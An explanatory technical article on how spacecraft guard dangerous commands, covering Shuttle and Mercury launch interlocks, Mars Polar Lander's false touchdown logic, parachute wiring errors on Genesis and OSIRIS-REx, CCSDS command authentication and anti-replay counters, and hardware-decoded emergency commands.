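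The countdown completed its reversible steps before igniting the two solid rocket boosters, which could not be shut down once lit. Ground crew removed a locking pin from each booster's safe-and-arm device before launch, and the device rotated to its armed position five minutes before liftoff. The three main engines started 6.6 seconds before liftoff. If they all reached 90% thrust within three seconds, the onboard computers sent the fire 1 command, then sent fire 2 when the countdown reached zero. If any engine fell short, the computers shut down all three and began returning the systems to a safe state.

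All three signals came from the same set of onboard computers. The signals protected well against a stray voltage or a stuck switch, but less well against an error in the launch software, which could in principle have sent all three.

Requiring three signals also means that a firing fails if any one of them is missing. On 7 October 2002, as Atlantis lifted off on mission STS-112, one of two redundant circuits failed to fire the explosives that released the Shuttle from the launch platform. The other circuit worked, and all eight hold-down bolts released. Spaceflight Now's *Engineers study glitch in shuttle firing circuit* (2002) described the crew as one failure away from a potentially catastrophic event.

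NASA's *IPR 114V-0004*, the Kennedy Space Center problem report, found that only the arm signal had definitely reached the controllers of the failed circuit. Without all three signals in the proper sequence, the controllers correctly did not release their energy. The signals ran through separate wires but shared one connector between the Shuttle and the launch platform. Investigators found corrosion on that connector's pins and a retention spring that pushed with 45.6 pounds of force (about 203 newtons) instead of the required 58 to 68. They never identified a single cause, but thought the most likely was a poor connection in the fire 1 path. The last test of that path was 3 hours and 45 minutes before launch, because engineers had no practical way to test it once live explosives were attached.

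The failure also kept the ground software from automatically making the ground equipment safe after liftoff. The software needed signals from both circuits to confirm liftoff, and because one sent none, it reported a launch cutoff even though the Shuttle had gone. NASA afterwards added procedures that let each ground system start its own safing. It also began replacing the connection's cables between flights, according to *Shuttle Ground Support Equipment (GSE) T-0 Umbilical to Space Shuttle Program (SSP)*, a later review of repeated failures at the connection.

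### Rockets that stayed armed on the pad

An uncrewed test of NASA's Mercury capsule on 21 November 1960 showed the danger of being unable to return a system to a safe state. The engine of Mercury-Redstone 1 shut down just after ignition, and the rocket rose about four inches (10 centimetres) before settling back on the pad. NASA traced the shutdown to a premature disconnection.

In a normal flight, the engine shuts down at the end of powered ascent, and the capsule discards its escape rocket because it no longer needs it. The capsule did the same on the pad, where the escape rocket flew off alone. NASA records that the parachutes then opened above a fully fuelled rocket. A memo in NASA's *The Four Inch Flight* calls the capsule's sequence "a normal one for the type of signal it received". The bolts joining the capsule to the rocket held because, according to Spaceflight Histories, they would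 fire only once acceleration had stopped, and the capsule's sensors read its weight on the pad as acceleration. That condition worked as an interlock, although its designers presumably had flight in mind.

The rocket now stood loose with its self-destruct system armed, and nobody could disarm that system until its battery ran down the next morning. The capsule's explosive devices were armed too, including the rockets meant to separate it from the booster and slow it for re-entry. The main parachute hung where a strong wind could have filled it and pulled the rocket over. The forecast was good, and engineers planned to bring the service tower back around the rocket in the morning. The capsule was undamaged and flew on another Redstone on 19 December.

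In December 1966, the launch of an uncrewed Soviet Soyuz spacecraft stopped at ignition, and workers returned to the pad while the escape system was still live. About half an hour later, the escape system fired and set the rocket alight, and the explosion killed at least one person. The usual explanation is that the gyroscopes held a fixed direction in space while the rocket turned with the Earth. The Earth turns 7.5 degrees in half an hour, enough for the system to register a dangerous tilt even though the rocket had not moved on the pad.

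A short timeout would have disarmed the Soyuz escape system before it fired, but it could also leave a crew without a means of escape during a delayed launch. When to disarm the system therefore has to depend on what is happening on the pad. If nobody is aboard, the system should be disarmed, and telemetry should confirm it, before anyone returns to the pad. If a crew is aboard, the system may have to stay armed until they can leave by another route, and the ground team has to keep clear in the meantime.

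## What does a spacecraft check before it obeys?

Flight software checks more than the order and timing of an arm-then-execute command, because both halves can arrive correctly while the spacecraft is pointing the wrong way. It also runs prerequisite checks on the spacecraft's state, which NASA requires for safety-critical commands (SWE-134).

After a restart, the software may have lost its record of which valves are open. If it assumes they are all closed, every later check could be based on a mistake. NASA's guidance for starting in a known safe state is to compare the hardware with its expected settings, confirm the operating mode and test the memory for corruption. If the computer keeps restarting, JPL has it rely on less and less of what it saved, until it reaches a configuration that engineers have fully tested.

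SWE-134 also calls for integrity checks on all software inputs and outputs. The software should not treat sensor values outside the possible range as measurements, nor the invalid readings that some sensors briefly produce as they power up. It can also compare a throttle setting with the engine's limits before sending it.

### The command, the spacecraft and the sequence

A spacecraft can detect some faults from the command alone, such as corruption, the wrong format or an impossible value. ECSS requires the spacecraft to reject an invalid command at the acceptance stage, before passing it to any other unit.

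Other commands are wrong only because of the spacecraft's condition or what came before them. JPL suggests that the software that receives commands check whether each one suits the current mode, and that the software that runs a particular device check whether the device is ready. JPL exempts commands whose consequences are clearly insignificant, which keeps the number of checks manageable.

NASA's guidance is to block a command until every prerequisite is "explicitly met". This is the stricter kind of interlock, which lists permitted states instead of forbidden ones.

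ECSS also calls for routine telemetry to show operators whether a command is currently allowed. This avoids wasted attempts, but it can't replace the onboard check at Mars because of the signal delay.

### A gate for an engine burn

Suppose an orbiter on its way to Mars needs a small course correction. Its engine passes hydrazine over a catalyst. A heater warms the catalyst first because cold starts wear it out. JPL requires hardware in contact with propellant to stay at least 10°C above the propellant's freezing point. Hydrazine freezes at about 2°C, so the lower limit here is 12°C. The other limits in this example are illustrative.

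```
WHEN a burn command arrives:

  # The command
  if the checksum is wrong:              reject "corrupted"
  if duration is not 1 to 600 seconds:   reject "out of range"

  # The spacecraft
  take one new set of readings
  if any reading is missing or invalid:  reject "no valid data"
  if mode is not MANOEUVRE:              reject "wrong mode"
  if pointing error is over 1 degree:    reject "wrong attitude"
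  if isolation valve is not open:        reject "valve closed"
  if propellant line is below 12 °C:     reject "line too cold"
  if catalyst heater is off:             reject "heater off"
  if battery charge is below 60%:        reject "low power"

  # The sequence
  if the steps before this were not
     heater on, valve open, arm:         reject "out of order"
  if the arming window has closed:       reject "not armed"

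  start the burn
```

Each "reject" ends the procedure and sends the reason to the ground. Here are three commands that reach the gate:

| | Command A | Command B | Command C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 40 seconds | 4,000 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Mode | Manoeuvre | Manoeuvre | Manoeuvre |
| Pointing error | 0.3° | 0.3° | 0.3° |
| Isolation valve | Open | Open | Open |
| Propellant line | 18°C | 18°C | 7°C |
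| Catalyst heater | On | On | On |
| Battery | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Earlier steps | Correct, still armed | Correct, still armed | Correct, still armed |
| **Result** | **Accepted** | **Rejected: out of range** | **Rejected: line too cold** |

An operator typed two extra zeros in command B, so the gate rejects it without reading any sensors. Command C is bit-for-bit identical to command A, but a heater on the propellant line has failed since the last telemetry. Ground checks could not have distinguished the two.

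If the operator had typed only one extra zero, the gate would have accepted a burn of 400 seconds. The gate tests whether a burn is possible, so it can't catch a possible burn that the navigators didn't want. A separate limit for each burn would catch more of these errors, provided the limit and the command come from different people or calculations.

The gate takes its readings as a set because mixing old and new data can produce a state that never existed. JPL gives the example of a vector, such as a pointing direction, with some components from before an update and some from after. The readings describe only the moment before the burn. The spacecraft could drift off target ten seconds later, so the software has to keep monitoring the pointing while the engine runs. For a burn that must happen on time, such as one to enter orbit, designers would suspend some of these checks.

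### Where the readings come from

ECSS requires the information used to decide whether a unit may be switched on to be independent of that unit. Suppose the thermometer on the propellant line gets its power from the engine's control electronics. While the electronics are off, the thermometer measures nothing, so the software would have to switch them on to find out whether doing so was safe. If the software converts the unpowered sensor's zero volts into 20°C, the check passes even though nothing was measured. ECSS's solution is to manage the power and temperature data needed before switch-on at a higher level than the unit.

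Like IAASS, it calls for direct measurements, especially for switches. It also calls for at least two independent measurements of the state of every mission-critical function.

Toggle commands make a device's state harder to predict because they reverse whatever state it is in. Suppose a stored sequence toggles the isolation valve before a burn, assuming it is closed. If an operator has already opened the valve, the toggle closes it and the gate rejects the burn. Likewise, if an operator has already closed the valve after a burn, a toggle meant to close it opens it instead. An absolute command such as "open the valve" has the same result from either starting state.

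JPL is less strict than ECSS about toggles and permits them if the same function also has absolute commands and telemetry. Its rule also covers step commands, such as "turn the antenna five degrees further", where one lost command makes every later position wrong. Repeating an absolute command is not an error, so ECSS requires the spacecraft to acknowledge a command as successful if its effect has already been achieved.

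### Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere. Its radio signal stopped as planned but never resumed. JPL's review board report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, traced the probable cause of the loss to a check that read an old signal.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines were supposed to shut off when the first leg touched down, because thrust that continued for more than 50 milliseconds could tip the lander over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a stored value for that leg to "true" after two touchdown readings in a row. However, it was not supposed to use the sensor data until the radar measured a height of 40 metres.

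The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. In tests, the jolt of unfolding made the sensors briefly signal a touchdown. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software stored "true". The sensors then went back to reading correctly, but the software never reset the stored value to "false".

About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software tested the sensors' health. It looked at the latest two readings from each leg and would have ignored any sensor that still indicated a touchdown. By then the sensors were reading correctly, so they passed. The software then checked three conditions for shutting off the engines:

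- the leg's stored touchdown value was true
- the sensor was healthy
- the radar had enabled the touchdown logic.

All three conditions were met, so the engines would have shut down immediately. The health test used the sensor's current readings, but the shutdown decision used the stored value, so the sensor could pass the test even though the stored value was false.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 metres per second squared, a fall from 40 metres would have brought it to the surface at:

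√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

Casani (2000), who chaired the review board, gave the same figure in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, compared with a planned landing speed of 2.4 metres per second.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence that a false touchdown signal shut off its engines comes from ground tests. False signals in the leg tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of at least 20 milliseconds was certain to produce two readings. Engineers then unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, twice in a cold vacuum chamber. One leg gave a signal of 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and another gave 25 milliseconds in the second, either of which would have shut off the engines. Casani called a false touchdown indication almost certain but acknowledged that no flight data could rule out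 other failures. The tests are strong evidence that the lander would have crashed if it descended as far as 40 metres, but they cannot establish whether it did.

#### How the error survived

The engineers had anticipated false signals. A system requirement prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but it did not mention the jolt from the legs and was missing from the software requirements. The software also had to start reading the sensors before entry, to keep the computer's workload steady. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* (2000), which reports the findings of a separate review, also identified the lack of a software requirement to clear false signals before using the data.

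A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers checked the touchdown code without considering that signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the software could not read the sensors because an error in a drawing had caused them to be wired incorrectly. The technicians fixed the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.

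Another test simulated a sensor stuck on "touchdown", and the software correctly ignored it. That gave the team some confidence, although a permanent false signal was the easier case. The error was discovered only after the loss, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines shut down later in the test.

The 2001 team added one line of code that reset the stored value to "false" at each reading. Stronger filtering would have been a poor substitute because a 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the software would have had to wait for five. After a real touchdown, five readings take up to 50 milliseconds, which is all the time allowed for stopping the engines.

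A spacecraft should sometimes store a brief signal. ECSS requires it to record important events that are too short for its regular telemetry to capture, such as the current through an explosive device, and such a record might have exposed WIRE's two-millisecond fault on the ground. But a stored record describes a past event, and JPL now requires fault monitors to reflect the spacecraft's current condition and to clear old symptoms.

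### Parachutes and a docked module

The Genesis capsule, which returned to Earth with samples of the solar wind on 8 September 2004, was designed to release its parachutes only after sensing deceleration from the atmosphere. According to Universe Today, a plunger in a switch should have closed a circuit when deceleration reached 3 g, arming the parachute system. As the deceleration eased, the plunger would have moved back and started the parachute sequence. NASA (2013) puts the planned opening of the first parachute about 19 miles (31 kilometres) above the ground.

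The Genesis capsule hit the Utah desert after its parachutes failed to open. A design error had left its switches upside down, so they could not sense the deceleration, according to the mishap board's findings in SpaceRef. *Investigators Find Preliminary Cause of Genesis Crash* (2004) reported that the error affected all four switches, in both the primary and backup systems. The backup could protect against a broken switch, but not against a drawing that had every switch upside down.

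OSIRIS-REx had a problem further along the same path when its capsule brought samples from the asteroid Bennu to Earth on 24 September 2023. NASA said that December that the likely cause was the word "main" in the wiring plans, which meant the main parachute on the side that sent the signals but the charge that deployed the small drogue parachute on the receiving side. Engineers connected the two, so the first signal, at about 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), cut the drogue's cord while it was still packed. When the drogue came out at about 9,000 feet, it flew away. The main parachute opened and the capsule landed safely. A check on the order of the outgoing signals would not have caught the error, because the signals were sent in the right order but wired to the wrong devices.

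The third case involved a crew, though nobody was hurt. On 29 July 2021, Russia's Nauka laboratory module fired its thrusters about three hours after docking with the International Space Station and began to turn the whole station. Vladimir Solovyov, who directed flights of the station's Russian segment, blamed a brief software failure that led the module to carry out a command to withdraw. NASA flight director Zebulon Scoville later said the station turned about one and a half times before controllers stopped it using thrusters elsewhere on the station.

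A spacecraft should obviously confirm that it is undocked before it starts a withdrawal burn. Solovyov's explanation leaves open whether Nauka had no such check, the command bypassed it, or the software had the wrong value for the module's state, and each of these faults would need a different repair.

### When a sensor fails or goes silent

The burn gate keeps the engine from firing if any reading is missing. That suits a course correction, which can usually wait a day while engineers investigate. The same rule would be wrong for a parachute. On Genesis, the parachutes stayed packed because a signal was missing.

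A missing switch signal alone cannot trigger the parachute, because the switch also gives no signal in space. A capsule on a well-known trajectory could use a timer as a backup. If the switch is still open long after the capsule should have entered the atmosphere, a faulty switch is the more likely explanation, and the parachute should open anyway. The timer would need its own protection against starting early, but a switch installed in the wrong orientation would not affect it.

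Software can make such choices only if it distinguishes "no" from "unknown". Mars Polar Lander's software treated a faulty reading as "no touchdown" while the lander was above 40 metres, which was reasonable because it could not have landed at that height. JPL requires software to keep working when regular inputs are temporarily missing, for example by estimating a position from the last known one. How long an old value stays useful depends on what it measures. A propellant line cools slowly, so a temperature from a minute ago may still be usable, but a pointing direction that old could be badly wrong.

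With several sensors, designers can let them vote. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false signal and a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real event, all independently:

| Signals needed to act | Chance of acting falsely | Chance of missing the event |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Any two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |

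Requiring touchdown signals from two of the three legs before shutting down the engines looks like the best compromise, but it might not have saved Mars Polar Lander, because one jolt disturbed all three legs. In the second vacuum test, the signals lasted 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds. The 25-millisecond signal was certain to register as a touchdown. The 16- and 12-millisecond signals had chances of 60% and 20%, depending on their timing relative to the sensor readings, so the chance that at least one of them also registered was about 68%. On uneven ground, waiting for a second leg to touch down could also have kept the engines running long enough to tip the lander over.

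For a function that is both must-work and must-not-work, a second kind of evidence is usually more useful than another copy of the same sensor. The lander's radar measured its height, and no leg could have been on the ground at 1,500 metres. The software used the radar to determine when it could shut off the engines, but should also have used it to determine which touchdown signals were valid.

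## How does a spacecraft know that a command is genuine?

A prerequisite check tests the state of the spacecraft but not who sent the command, so a well-formed forgery can pass it. Whether to trust a command depends on four separate questions:

- Did the command arrive intact?
- Did it come from the right sender?
- Is that sender allowed to give it?
- Does the sender mean it?

A spacecraft can calculate whether a command is intact and where it came from, with a tiny chance of error. Whether the command is allowed depends on rules that each mission must write for itself. The sender's intent is the hardest to establish, because a mistaken command can look exactly like a deliberate one.

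### Noise and forgery

Receivers commonly detect damage with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The ground performs a kind of long division on the bits of a frame and appends the remainder. The spacecraft repeats the division and discards the frame if the remainders differ. A 16-bit CRC misses about one corrupted frame in 33,000, according to *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) by CCSDS, the committee through which space agencies agree on common data formats. Other codes on the radio link catch many errors too. But a CRC can't stop an attacker, because the method is public and anyone can calculate the right remainder for a forged command.

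A message authentication code (MAC) also depends on the contents of the frame, but calculating it requires a secret key that only the control centre and the spacecraft hold. An attacker who has recorded thousands of commands with their codes still cannot work out the code for a new one. The CCSDS standard for protecting space links (355.0-B) recommends a 128-bit code for commands, calculated using the AES-CMAC algorithm and a 256-bit key. CCSDS doubled the key length from 128 bits as a precaution against quantum computers. ISO's *Space data link security protocol* (2016) made the CCSDS protocol an international standard.

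A MAC detects noise even better than a CRC does, so in principle it could check for both noise and forgery. CCSDS keeps the two checks separate because, with a MAC alone, operators couldn't tell a bad radio link from an attack.

Encryption controls who can read a command, but someone without the key may still be able to alter an encrypted frame. CCSDS warns that encryption without authentication can give operators a false sense of security. Its baseline therefore uses authentication alone for commands, and both authentication and encryption for data from the spacecraft.

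### One frame accepted and its copy rejected

An attacker may be able to record and replay a genuine command instead of forging one, which ESA lists among the direct attacks on space links. The recorded frame still carries the valid MAC that the control centre calculated. The time limit in arm-then-execute commanding does not stop this attack either, because someone who records both commands can replay them with the original gap.

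To prevent this, the control centre numbers each frame from a 32-bit counter and includes the number in the data the MAC protects. The spacecraft accepts a frame only if its number is higher than the last one accepted and falls within a set range called the window.

Suppose a satellite's last accepted frame was number 1,041 and its window is 100. The control centre sends a burn command as frame 1,042. The satellite first checks the CRC, the format and the spacecraft's identification number. It then uses a short index in the frame to select the key and algorithm. It calculates its own MAC from the frame and compares it with the one that arrived. They match, and 1,042 is within the window, so the satellite passes the command on to be carried out.

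An attacker has recorded the frame and transmits it the next day, by which time the satellite has accepted frames up to 1,310. The attacker then tries again with the number changed to 1,311:

| Check | Original frame | Exact copy, a day later | Copy with a new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | Correct | Correct | Correct, because the attacker recalculated it |
| MAC | Matches | Matches | Does not match |
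| Counter | 1,042 follows 1,041 | 1,042 is below 1,310 | 1,311 would be acceptable |
| **Result** | **Accepted** | **Rejected as a replay** | **Rejected as a forgery** |

The MAC also covers the channel a frame travels on, so the attacker cannot redirect a recorded command to another channel.

The counter is less effective against delay. If interference keeps a frame from reaching the satellite, an attacker who recorded it could deliver it hours later, and the satellite would accept it if no newer frame had arrived. CCSDS prefers a counter but mentions a timestamp as an alternative. With a timestamp, the satellite could reject commands that were too old, but it would also reject genuine ones if its clock was wrong.

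### The chance of guessing a code

The attacker can also send a forged command with one random MAC after another. For its worst case, CCSDS assumes that someone transmits 64 commands a second without a break for 48 hours, the longest it expects one key to stay in use. That allows 11,059,200 guesses. For a code of n bits, the chance that one of them is right is 11,059,200 divided by 2ⁿ:

| Length of code | Chance for one guess | Chance over 48 hours |
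|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | Certain, within about 17 minutes |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 388 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 billion billion | 1 in 1.7 trillion |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 3.1 × 10³¹ |

CCSDS wanted a successful guess to be about as unlikely as an undetected transmission error. That required 78 to 118 bits, depending on the quality of the radio link, and CCSDS rounded up to 128.

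A shorter code would be safe if the spacecraft stopped accepting attempts after a few wrong guesses, as a cash machine does. CCSDS rejects this approach because an attacker could lock out the rightful operator by sending just a few bad frames.

At these odds, an attacker would do better to steal the key or break into the control centre, where equipment adds a valid code to any command the operators' software produces. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) therefore advises missions to protect the process that generates commands as well as the radio link.

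### What the standards require

The October 2025 edition of the European (ECSS) standard is fairly permissive. It requires a level of security that suits the mission's needs. Only a note recommends the CCSDS protocol, with its baseline for authenticating commands, and a companion standard for managing keys.

NASA's standard, NASA-STD-1006A, is stricter. It requires projects to encrypt the whole path from the operations centre to the spacecraft, using cryptography that meets a US federal standard. If the main command link is encrypted, any backup link must at least authenticate commands. NASA directs its programmes to implement the standard but makes some provision for older projects.

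A mission that follows the CCSDS baseline does not meet NASA's main requirement, because the baseline authenticates commands but does not encrypt them. Encryption alone appears to satisfy the wording of that requirement, but it does not protect against the altered frames that CCSDS warns about. NASA's guidance mostly resolves this mismatch by advising missions to use both encryption and authentication wherever possible.

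NASA allows some exceptions. Lower-priority missions without propulsion may authenticate without encrypting, presumably because an attacker could not steer them into anything. Missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth may relax the controls on the radio link if these would be a serious burden and the threat is low. The CCSDS baseline adds 22 bytes to each frame, and CCSDS acknowledges that its protocol can lengthen the shortest transmissions by more than half, which matters when operators are trying to reach a tumbling spacecraft over a weak link. The threat is lower at Mars because few organisations have a transmitter that could reach a spacecraft there. But a Mars mission spends roughly its first week within 2 million kilometres of Earth, so it makes sense to have authentication on board and relax it later if necessary.

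### Evidence of weak practice

NASA's reasons for the standard are the best evidence that the danger is practical. NASA cites incidents on the command links of civil missions that showed a potential to affect safe operations. It also experimented on spacecraft at the end of their missions and found those without encryption or authentication "particularly susceptible". NASA does not name the missions or describe the incidents in the standard. It says that operators can easily miss an intrusion if they don't know what to look for, and it requires training in how to report unexplained interference.

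*scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal for a new internet standard, which anyone can submit), states that many older, commercial and small satellites still use commands with neither encryption nor authentication. The draft argues for a new protocol, so its claim is weaker evidence than a survey of satellites would be. The claim is plausible, though, because CCSDS says that before its own protocol, each mission that wanted to authenticate commands had to invent its own solution.

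Shared software makes authentication easier to adopt. CryptoLib (2024), a NASA project, implements the CCSDS protocol entirely in software, for use on the ground and in flight. However, one programming error can affect every mission that uses the same code. The code that reads incoming frames is especially exposed because it has to process unauthenticated data to find the key index, counter and MAC before it can check whether a frame is genuine. If it mishandles a malformed frame, an attacker might crash the software or take control of it without having to guess a valid MAC, even if the MAC is 128 bits long.

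### Locking out the rightful operator

Authentication can also block genuine commands. If radiation or a malfunction corrupts the stored keys, the spacecraft rejects every command as a forgery.

The counters can also drift apart. Suppose the satellite in the example starts tumbling after frame 1,310, and operators send 150 commands that it never receives. Their next frame is number 1,461, but the satellite will accept only 1,311 to 1,410. Even if its receiver has recovered, the satellite rejects the frame as out of range, and each new attempt moves the ground's counter further ahead. Operators could correct their counter if they could read the satellite's from telemetry, but a tumbling satellite may not be able to send any.

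A wider window would tolerate more lost frames. But if faulty ground software sent a frame with a number near the top of the 32-bit range, a satellite with a very wide window would accept it and then reject every frame with a lower number.

Ordinary retransmission can cause a smaller version of the same problem. Spacecraft links often number frames separately so that the ground can resend any that are lost. If frame 50 arrives damaged, the link holds back 51 and 52 until frame 50 has been resent. If an operator meanwhile sends an urgent command as frame 53, using a mode that skips the queue, the satellite accepts it and then rejects the resent frames 50 to 52 as replays because their numbers are too low. According to CCSDS, the satellite reports these rejections as security failures. CCSDS advises against mixing the two kinds of frame on one channel while earlier frames are still waiting.

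For serious lockouts, CCSDS recommends a recovery mode with its own key and counter, which operators never use for routine work. The spacecraft keeps them in memory that survives a loss of power and that no command can erase. Operators can then authenticate a command to load new keys, reset the main counter or switch to a spare transmitter. They can do this without telemetry, since the recovery counter should not have changed since they last used it. But operators can't revoke the recovery key, so if someone steals it, the spacecraft is vulnerable for the rest of its life.

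Some projects ask for a simpler way to recover, a "clear mode" in which the spacecraft accepts commands without authentication. For security reasons, CCSDS does not recommend this mode, but it accepts that the mode may be justified for a civilian mission more likely to be lost through a broken command link than through a forged command. In that case, onboard fault protection could turn it on automatically. SPARTA's *Malicious Use of hardware commands*, part of the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, advises against any mode that lets someone disable cryptography on the command link.

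SPARTA's position seems the better default, because a recovery key lets operators regain control without making the spacecraft accept commands from anyone else. An attacker could also try to trigger an automatic clear mode. If the spacecraft stopped authenticating commands after a week of silence, for example, someone could try to jam its receiver for a week. The CCSDS protocol does not protect against jamming.

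### Permission and intent

A valid MAC shows that the sender had the key. If everyone in a control centre sends commands through the same equipment with the same key, the spacecraft can't distinguish a flight director from a trainee. ECSS defines authorization separately, as the right of an authenticated sender to perform a function, and CCSDS left access control out of its protocol.

Missions therefore have to add their own restrictions. SPARTA suggests giving operators accounts with different privileges, or requiring an extra passphrase for critical commands, including those that go directly to hardware. A mission can also use separate keys for separate channels. The camera team's key could then work only on the camera's channel, but the spacecraft would also have to refuse engine commands that arrive there. Such restrictions cover only the commands the owner knows about, and SPARTA warns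 that spacecraft built from existing designs may contain leftover commands the owner was never told about.

Authentication does not protect against an authorized operator's mistake. The upload that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor came from its own team, so it would have passed authentication. Authentication also can't catch a mistake when one operator can send both the arm and execute commands, because both will carry valid codes. A mission could require a different person's key for each step, so that one operator's mistake would only leave the system armed until the timer ran out. But if both people believed the wrong command was right, the spacecraft would accept both messages as genuine and carry out the command.

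## How can the ground command a spacecraft whose software has failed?

If a spacecraft's flight software stops running, it cannot interpret commands from the ground. Operators then restart the computer or switch to a spare by sending hardware-decoded commands, which circuits carry out without the flight software. These commands also skip the software's prerequisite checks, so designers have to find other ways to keep them from doing harm.

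ECSS defines three terms for this equipment in its 2025 operability standard:

- An essential telecommand is one that the spacecraft distributes without involving onboard software.
- A high priority command is an electrical pulse that a command pulse distribution unit sends straight to a piece of hardware.
- High priority telemetry shows the current state of mission-critical equipment and is available under all circumstances.

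### From a radio signal to a relay

The MA28140, a radiation-resistant chip that follows European telecommand standards, combines a decoder with the core of a pulse distribution unit. According to Dynex's *MA28140 Packet Telecommand Decoder* (2001), it processes a pulse command as follows:

1. It searches up to six receiver inputs at once for a 16-bit pattern that marks the start of a message.
2. It reads the message in blocks of eight bytes, corrects any block with a single wrong bit, and stops at a block it cannot correct.
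3. It checks the frame's length and checksum, and the numbers that identify the spacecraft and the decoder.
4. If authentication is on, it checks the signature.
5. It reads a six-bit address. Address 0 belongs to the pulse distribution unit, and most of the others lead to the spacecraft's data system.
6. It checks the command packet's own checksum and length, and compares its destination number with one in read-only memory. If anything is wrong, it erases the packet.

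The chip can therefore recognise a pulse command from an address and a stored number, without running a program.

Each instruction in the packet specifies an output and a pulse length. In the format set by ECSS (2016), which ECSS's *Active Standards* still listed in June 2026, an instruction has 16 bits. Twelve select the output, three set the length and one is spare. An instruction for output 37 with a length setting of 2 looks like this:

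```
output 37       spare    length 2
000000100101    0        010
```

The pulse lasts for a fixed unit of time multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the length setting, from 0 to 7. If the unit is 12 milliseconds, this pulse, with a length setting of 2, lasts 48 milliseconds. ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024), a draft revision of the same standard, requires a unit of 10 to 15 milliseconds, so pulses can last from 10 milliseconds to 1.92 seconds.

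The pulse typically drives a relay. A latching relay stays in its new position after the pulse ends, so 48 milliseconds of current can switch on a computer and leave it on. A pulse from another output switches the computer off. Designers have to specify the shortest and longest pulse for each connected output, because a pulse that is too short might not move the relay and one that is too long might damage it.

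Twelve bits can address 4,096 outputs, but a manufacturer may wire only some of them. The MA28140, for example, can control 256. The same design can also be built into a larger chip using the circuit description in ESA's *PTCD*.

### A deliberately short list

ECSS gives five examples of functions that essential telecommands can control. One involves a watchdog, which is a timer that restarts the computer if the software stops responding. Another involves a reconfiguration module, which is hardware that switches to spare units after a failure.

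| Function | Use in an emergency | Effect of a mistaken command |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on or off | Replace a failed computer with its spare | Onboard operations may stop |
| Computer reset | Restart software that has hung | The spacecraft drops its planned work |
| Watchdog on or off | Stop a faulty timer from causing repeated restarts | The next hang may last until the ground notices |
| Reconfiguration module on or off | Stop unnecessary switching between units | A failed unit may stay in use |
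| Transmitter on or off | Restore contact with Earth | The spacecraft goes silent |

The MA28140 decoder doesn't need a command to select a receiver because it searches all its inputs at once. Operators can choose between two of these decoders by changing one bit of an address in the frame. This arrangement is safer than switching receivers because no command has to turn off a working receiver to make the other available.

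Power switches are another likely addition. ECSS does not include them in its five examples, but it requires high priority telemetry on critical latching current limiters, which cut power to a unit that draws too much current. If a limiter has cut power to the computer, operators need a way to restore power that does not depend on the computer.

According to TU Delft, the direct route typically uses analogue components, which radiation is less likely to disturb. Adding more direct commands would require more wiring and more circuits that could fail, and more mistaken commands could bypass the software's checks. ECSS requires operators to be able to command every onboard device individually, but an ordinary data link is enough for most of them.

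### Restarting a silent orbiter

If the main computer on a Mars orbiter hangs and its watchdog fails to restart it, routine telemetry stops because the software produces it. High-priority telemetry continues as long as a transmitter is on, and it shows that the main computer still has power.

Operators first send a reset, the smallest step that might work. If routine telemetry does not return, they switch off the main computer and switch on the spare. Once the spare is running, they can return to ordinary commands, starting with those that help them find out what went wrong.

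Ground controllers wait for telemetry after each step. ECSS does not require the spacecraft to acknowledge that it has accepted a pulse command, but the command's effect must be visible in telemetry that does not depend on the equipment being switched. The spacecraft does not store high-priority telemetry, so if the orbiter is behind Mars when the spare starts, the telemetry from that moment is lost.

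The MA28140 also reports whether the last pulse packet passed its checks and, if so, gives the packet's sequence number. Operators could use this number to tell which of several attempts got through. However, the 2016 ECSS format sets this number to zero in every pulse packet, so all the attempts would look the same. The 2024 draft lets each mission choose the numbers.

If the transmitter is off too, operators must send commands without seeing any response. The decoder may reject all their ordinary frames if the frame numbers are out of sequence, so the MA28140 also accepts "expedited" frames, which skip the sequence check. Dynex intends them for recovery when there is no telemetry. Operators can send "transmitter on" in an expedited frame, wait for the signal's round trip to Mars, and send it again if they hear nothing. Repeating it is harmless because it is an absolute command.

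A direct command still needs a working receiver, a powered decoder and an antenna that can pick up the signal. It could not have revived Mars Global Surveyor, for example, once both of the spacecraft's batteries were flat.

### What the direct route leaves out

A hardware-decoded command passes through several of the same checks as an ordinary one, but not those that depend on the state of the spacecraft:

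| Check | Ordinary command | Hardware-decoded command |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission errors | Yes | Yes |
| Valid address and format | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication | If the mission uses it | Only if it happens before or in the decoder |
| Mode, pointing and temperature | Yes, in flight software | No |
| Order and timing of steps | Yes, in flight software | Only if other circuits enforce it |

A mistaken pulse command is also hard to stop. The MA28140 has no command to abort a packet it has accepted, and it ignores any new pulse packet until it has finished the current one. If an operator puts six pulses in one packet and notices a mistake after the first, the other five still go out. Sending one pulse per packet takes longer but lets the operator check each result.

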